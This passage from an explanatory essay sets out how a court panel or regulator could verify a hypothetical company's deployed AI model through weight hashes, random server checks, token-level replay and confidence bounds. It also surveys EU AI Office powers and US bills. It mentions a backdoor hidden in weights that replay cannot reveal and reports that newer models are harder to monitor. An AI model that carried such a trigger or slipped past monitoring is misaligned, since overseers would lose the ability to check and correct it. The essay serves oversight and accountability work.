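The panel first has to establish that it is examining the model that customers use. Larkfield registers a hash of its weights, which acts as a fingerprint for the file, and the panel compares this with the hash of the file it is examining. If the hashes match, the panel has the registered weights.

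But the servers that answer customers could be running something else. To check this, the panel picks some of those servers at random, without notice, and runs its program on the files they have loaded. Larkfield has to register the weights in the form the servers use, because rounding the weights or splitting them among several chips changes the hash completely, and the panel can't tell from a hash whether the change came from a harmless conversion or a different model.

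The panel must also check the software around the weights. In the invented case, Larkfield tested and released the same weights, but the filter differed. The weights' hashes would have matched, and the panel would have missed the deception. Larkfield therefore has to register the filters, system prompts, settings and serving code too.

Finally, Larkfield may have left servers off its list. The panel can check for this by comparing totals. If Wren answered 10 million requests in a day and the listed servers handled 9.2 million, some other system answered the remaining 800,000. The panel needs to take the total for Wren from a separate source, such as billing records or the network equipment that receives the requests, because whoever hid the servers might also have edited the servers' logs.

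### Replaying requests

A replay tests whether the whole system behaves as it should, which the hashes can't do. The panel picks random requests from the logs, runs them through the inspected copy and compares the results with the answers customers received.

Two answers may differ even if nothing is wrong, and the random choice of tokens is only one cause. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, the answers can still differ, because computers round the result of each addition and so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits,

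(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

A server processes many users' requests together, and how many it is handling at a given moment can change the order in which it adds numbers. This alters the results only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. Each token influences all the later ones, so the answers then diverge. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

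A replayed answer may also differ from the original for ordinary reasons. Wren may have searched the web and found a page that has since changed, and the system prompt may include the date. The panel needs to restore the original page and date before it replays a request.

Comparing finished answers word for word would therefore produce many false alarms. A better method is to check the logged answer one token at a time. For each token, the panel gives the inspected copy the original request and the part of the answer before that token, then records the probability the copy assigns to it. If the same model wrote the logged answer, most of these probabilities should be fairly high. An answer from a different model would contain more tokens with low probabilities.

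The panel has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a mismatch. It can replay a few hundred requests on two machines known to be running the same version of Wren, to learn how much their answers normally differ, and then replay them on an older version to see how much larger the difference is. The threshold should fall between the two results. Very short answers are nearly useless here, since almost any model might answer "Yes."

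Privacy complicates the test because the replay has to use the customer's exact words. If Larkfield removes names and addresses first, as OpenAI did with its logs in the copyright case, the copy receives a different input and may give a different answer. Larkfield should leave the text intact on its own machines and let the panel's program run the comparison there. The panel's members would then read only the conversations that produced a mismatch.

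Larkfield could also tamper with the logs. To check for this, the panel can open ordinary customer accounts, send its own requests and later confirm that the logs show those requests with the answers it received.

### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose the panel replays *n* requests and finds no mismatch. If a share *p* of all requests really went to a different model, the probability of finding none would be

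(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For small *p*, the solution is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

So 300 clean checks give an upper bound of 1% on the mismatch rate, and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the rate were 1%, the panel would have only about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean checks in a row.

If Wren answers 10 million requests a day, a bound of 0.1% still allows 10,000 answers a day to come from another model. To lower the bound to one in a million, the panel would need 3 million checks.

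The formula assumes that the checks are random and independent, and that each one would detect a mismatch. If the panel took all 3,000 requests from one server on one afternoon, it would learn little about other servers or other times. If its comparison caught only half of the real mismatches, 300 clean checks would give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Spreading 3,000 checks over two years gives only 125 a month, so the bound for any single month is 2.4%, and Larkfield could have used a different model for a few days without the panel noticing.

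Rare requests are a bigger problem. If one customer in 10,000 asks for dangerous medical advice, a random sample of 3,000 requests will probably contain no such question. The panel would then not notice that the filter is missing, because its absence affects only those customers. The panel should take a second sample from medical requests only and calculate a separate bound for them.

Replays cannot reveal a behaviour that Larkfield has deliberately hidden in the weights. The inspected and deployed copies have the same weights, including any hidden trigger, so their outputs will match every time. The replay shows only that customers get the model the panel examined. The panel can test whether that model is safe, but testing can only partly answer that question.

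The safety tests come last. The panel sends the released version of Wren the same 2,000 medical requests that Larkfield used. If it gets 60 harmful answers, Larkfield's figure of four was clearly wrong for this version. If it gets seven, the panel can't conclude much, because a true rate of four in 2,000 would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. The panel should also write new requests of its own, since Larkfield may have trained Wren on the original ones.

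One mismatch or bad result should not automatically put Larkfield in contempt. The panel should report it, give the company a week to explain and then tell the judge whether the explanation holds up.

### If the case were about monopoly

In a different version of the case, Larkfield's safety report was accurate, but many companies build products on Wren's API, and Larkfield slowed it down for those that competed with Larkfield. A judge finds that this was part of an unlawful scheme to keep a monopoly. The purpose of disclosure is now to help rivals compete, so an order that sends material to three experts in confidence would be nearly useless.

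The rivals might ask for the weights, but they would face the objection to cloning that defeated the states in the Microsoft case. The weights might also be less useful than the rivals expect, because their copy would be outdated once Larkfield released the next version.

Access to the API fits this violation better. The judge could order Larkfield to offer rivals the same versions of the model that its own products use, on the same day and with the same speed and limits. A rival could start immediately because it had already built its product on the API. The order would also be easy to test, since an overseer could send identical requests through Wren and through a rival's account and compare the delays without seeing inside the model.

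However, a rival that uses the API still depends on Larkfield and keeps paying it. If the unlawful conduct was an exclusive contract with phone makers, rivals may need data more than access, as they did in the search case. The data they would need is the user ratings and corrections that Larkfield learned from. This is harder to share safely than search queries, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. A judge could avoid much of the privacy problem by making Larkfield let users export their own conversations to another chatbot. That would help rivals win customers, though they would learn only from users who switched.

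Ordering Larkfield to disclose the weights would make sense if rivals had to run the model themselves, for instance because their customers are hospitals that can't send records to an outside company. Even then, the judge could first consider ordering Larkfield to install and run the model on the hospitals' premises.

### What Europe can already demand

Regulators can also compel access to a model, and the European Commission can do so without first proving that a developer broke the law. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office's enforcement powers over these models date from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

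The first power, under the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation that the law requires, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The second power is to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code."

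Article 92 doesn't mention weights, which left the same gap that an older order for a chatbot's "source code" would have. The European Commission's July regulation closes that gap by specifying that access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

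A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. In extreme cases, the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," a spokesman said on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

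So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

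In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. That suggests the Commission had not yet used Article 92 by late November. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. An EU regulator that read only Larkfield's safety report would likewise have relied on Larkfield's own claims.

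### The American bills

The United States had no comparable law in early December 2026, but Congress had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Standard for release |
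| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models must meet the government's safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the closest access. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and before release. Two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would also provide civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues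 think the bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much of their research is done by AI, including work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

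The White House, meanwhile, is relying on voluntary pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired by Larkfield could have asked Larkfield which version it tested, but could not have relied on a judge to make it answer.

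### Regulator or court?

A regulator can inspect a model before anyone is harmed. It can also put the same questions to every developer, keep a permanent technical staff and change its tests as models improve. A court has to wait until someone with a legal claim sues, and its order normally binds only the losing company. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation, whereas a US judge can issue a preliminary injunction only in a lawsuit already filed.

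In other ways a court can do more than an evaluation under Article 92, which is not meant to compensate a person whom Wren's advice injured or to make Larkfield open its API to rivals. A court can also act when the regulator chooses not to. A company that builds on a general-purpose model may complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but the Commission decides whether to pursue the complaint, whereas a private plaintiff with a valid claim can insist on a ruling. Each side in the lawsuit can also question the other's witnesses under oath, which is a good way to find out why a company left out a filter.

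A court can also order disclosure from companies that a statute on general-purpose models doesn't cover. Suppose Larkfield had built Wren on another company's model instead of training its own, and had lied about testing the result. The AI Office's powers under Articles 91 and 92 apply to the developer of the underlying model, which in this case did nothing wrong. A court could still order Larkfield to disclose its filter, prompts and test records, but it would need a separate order for anything that only the other company held.
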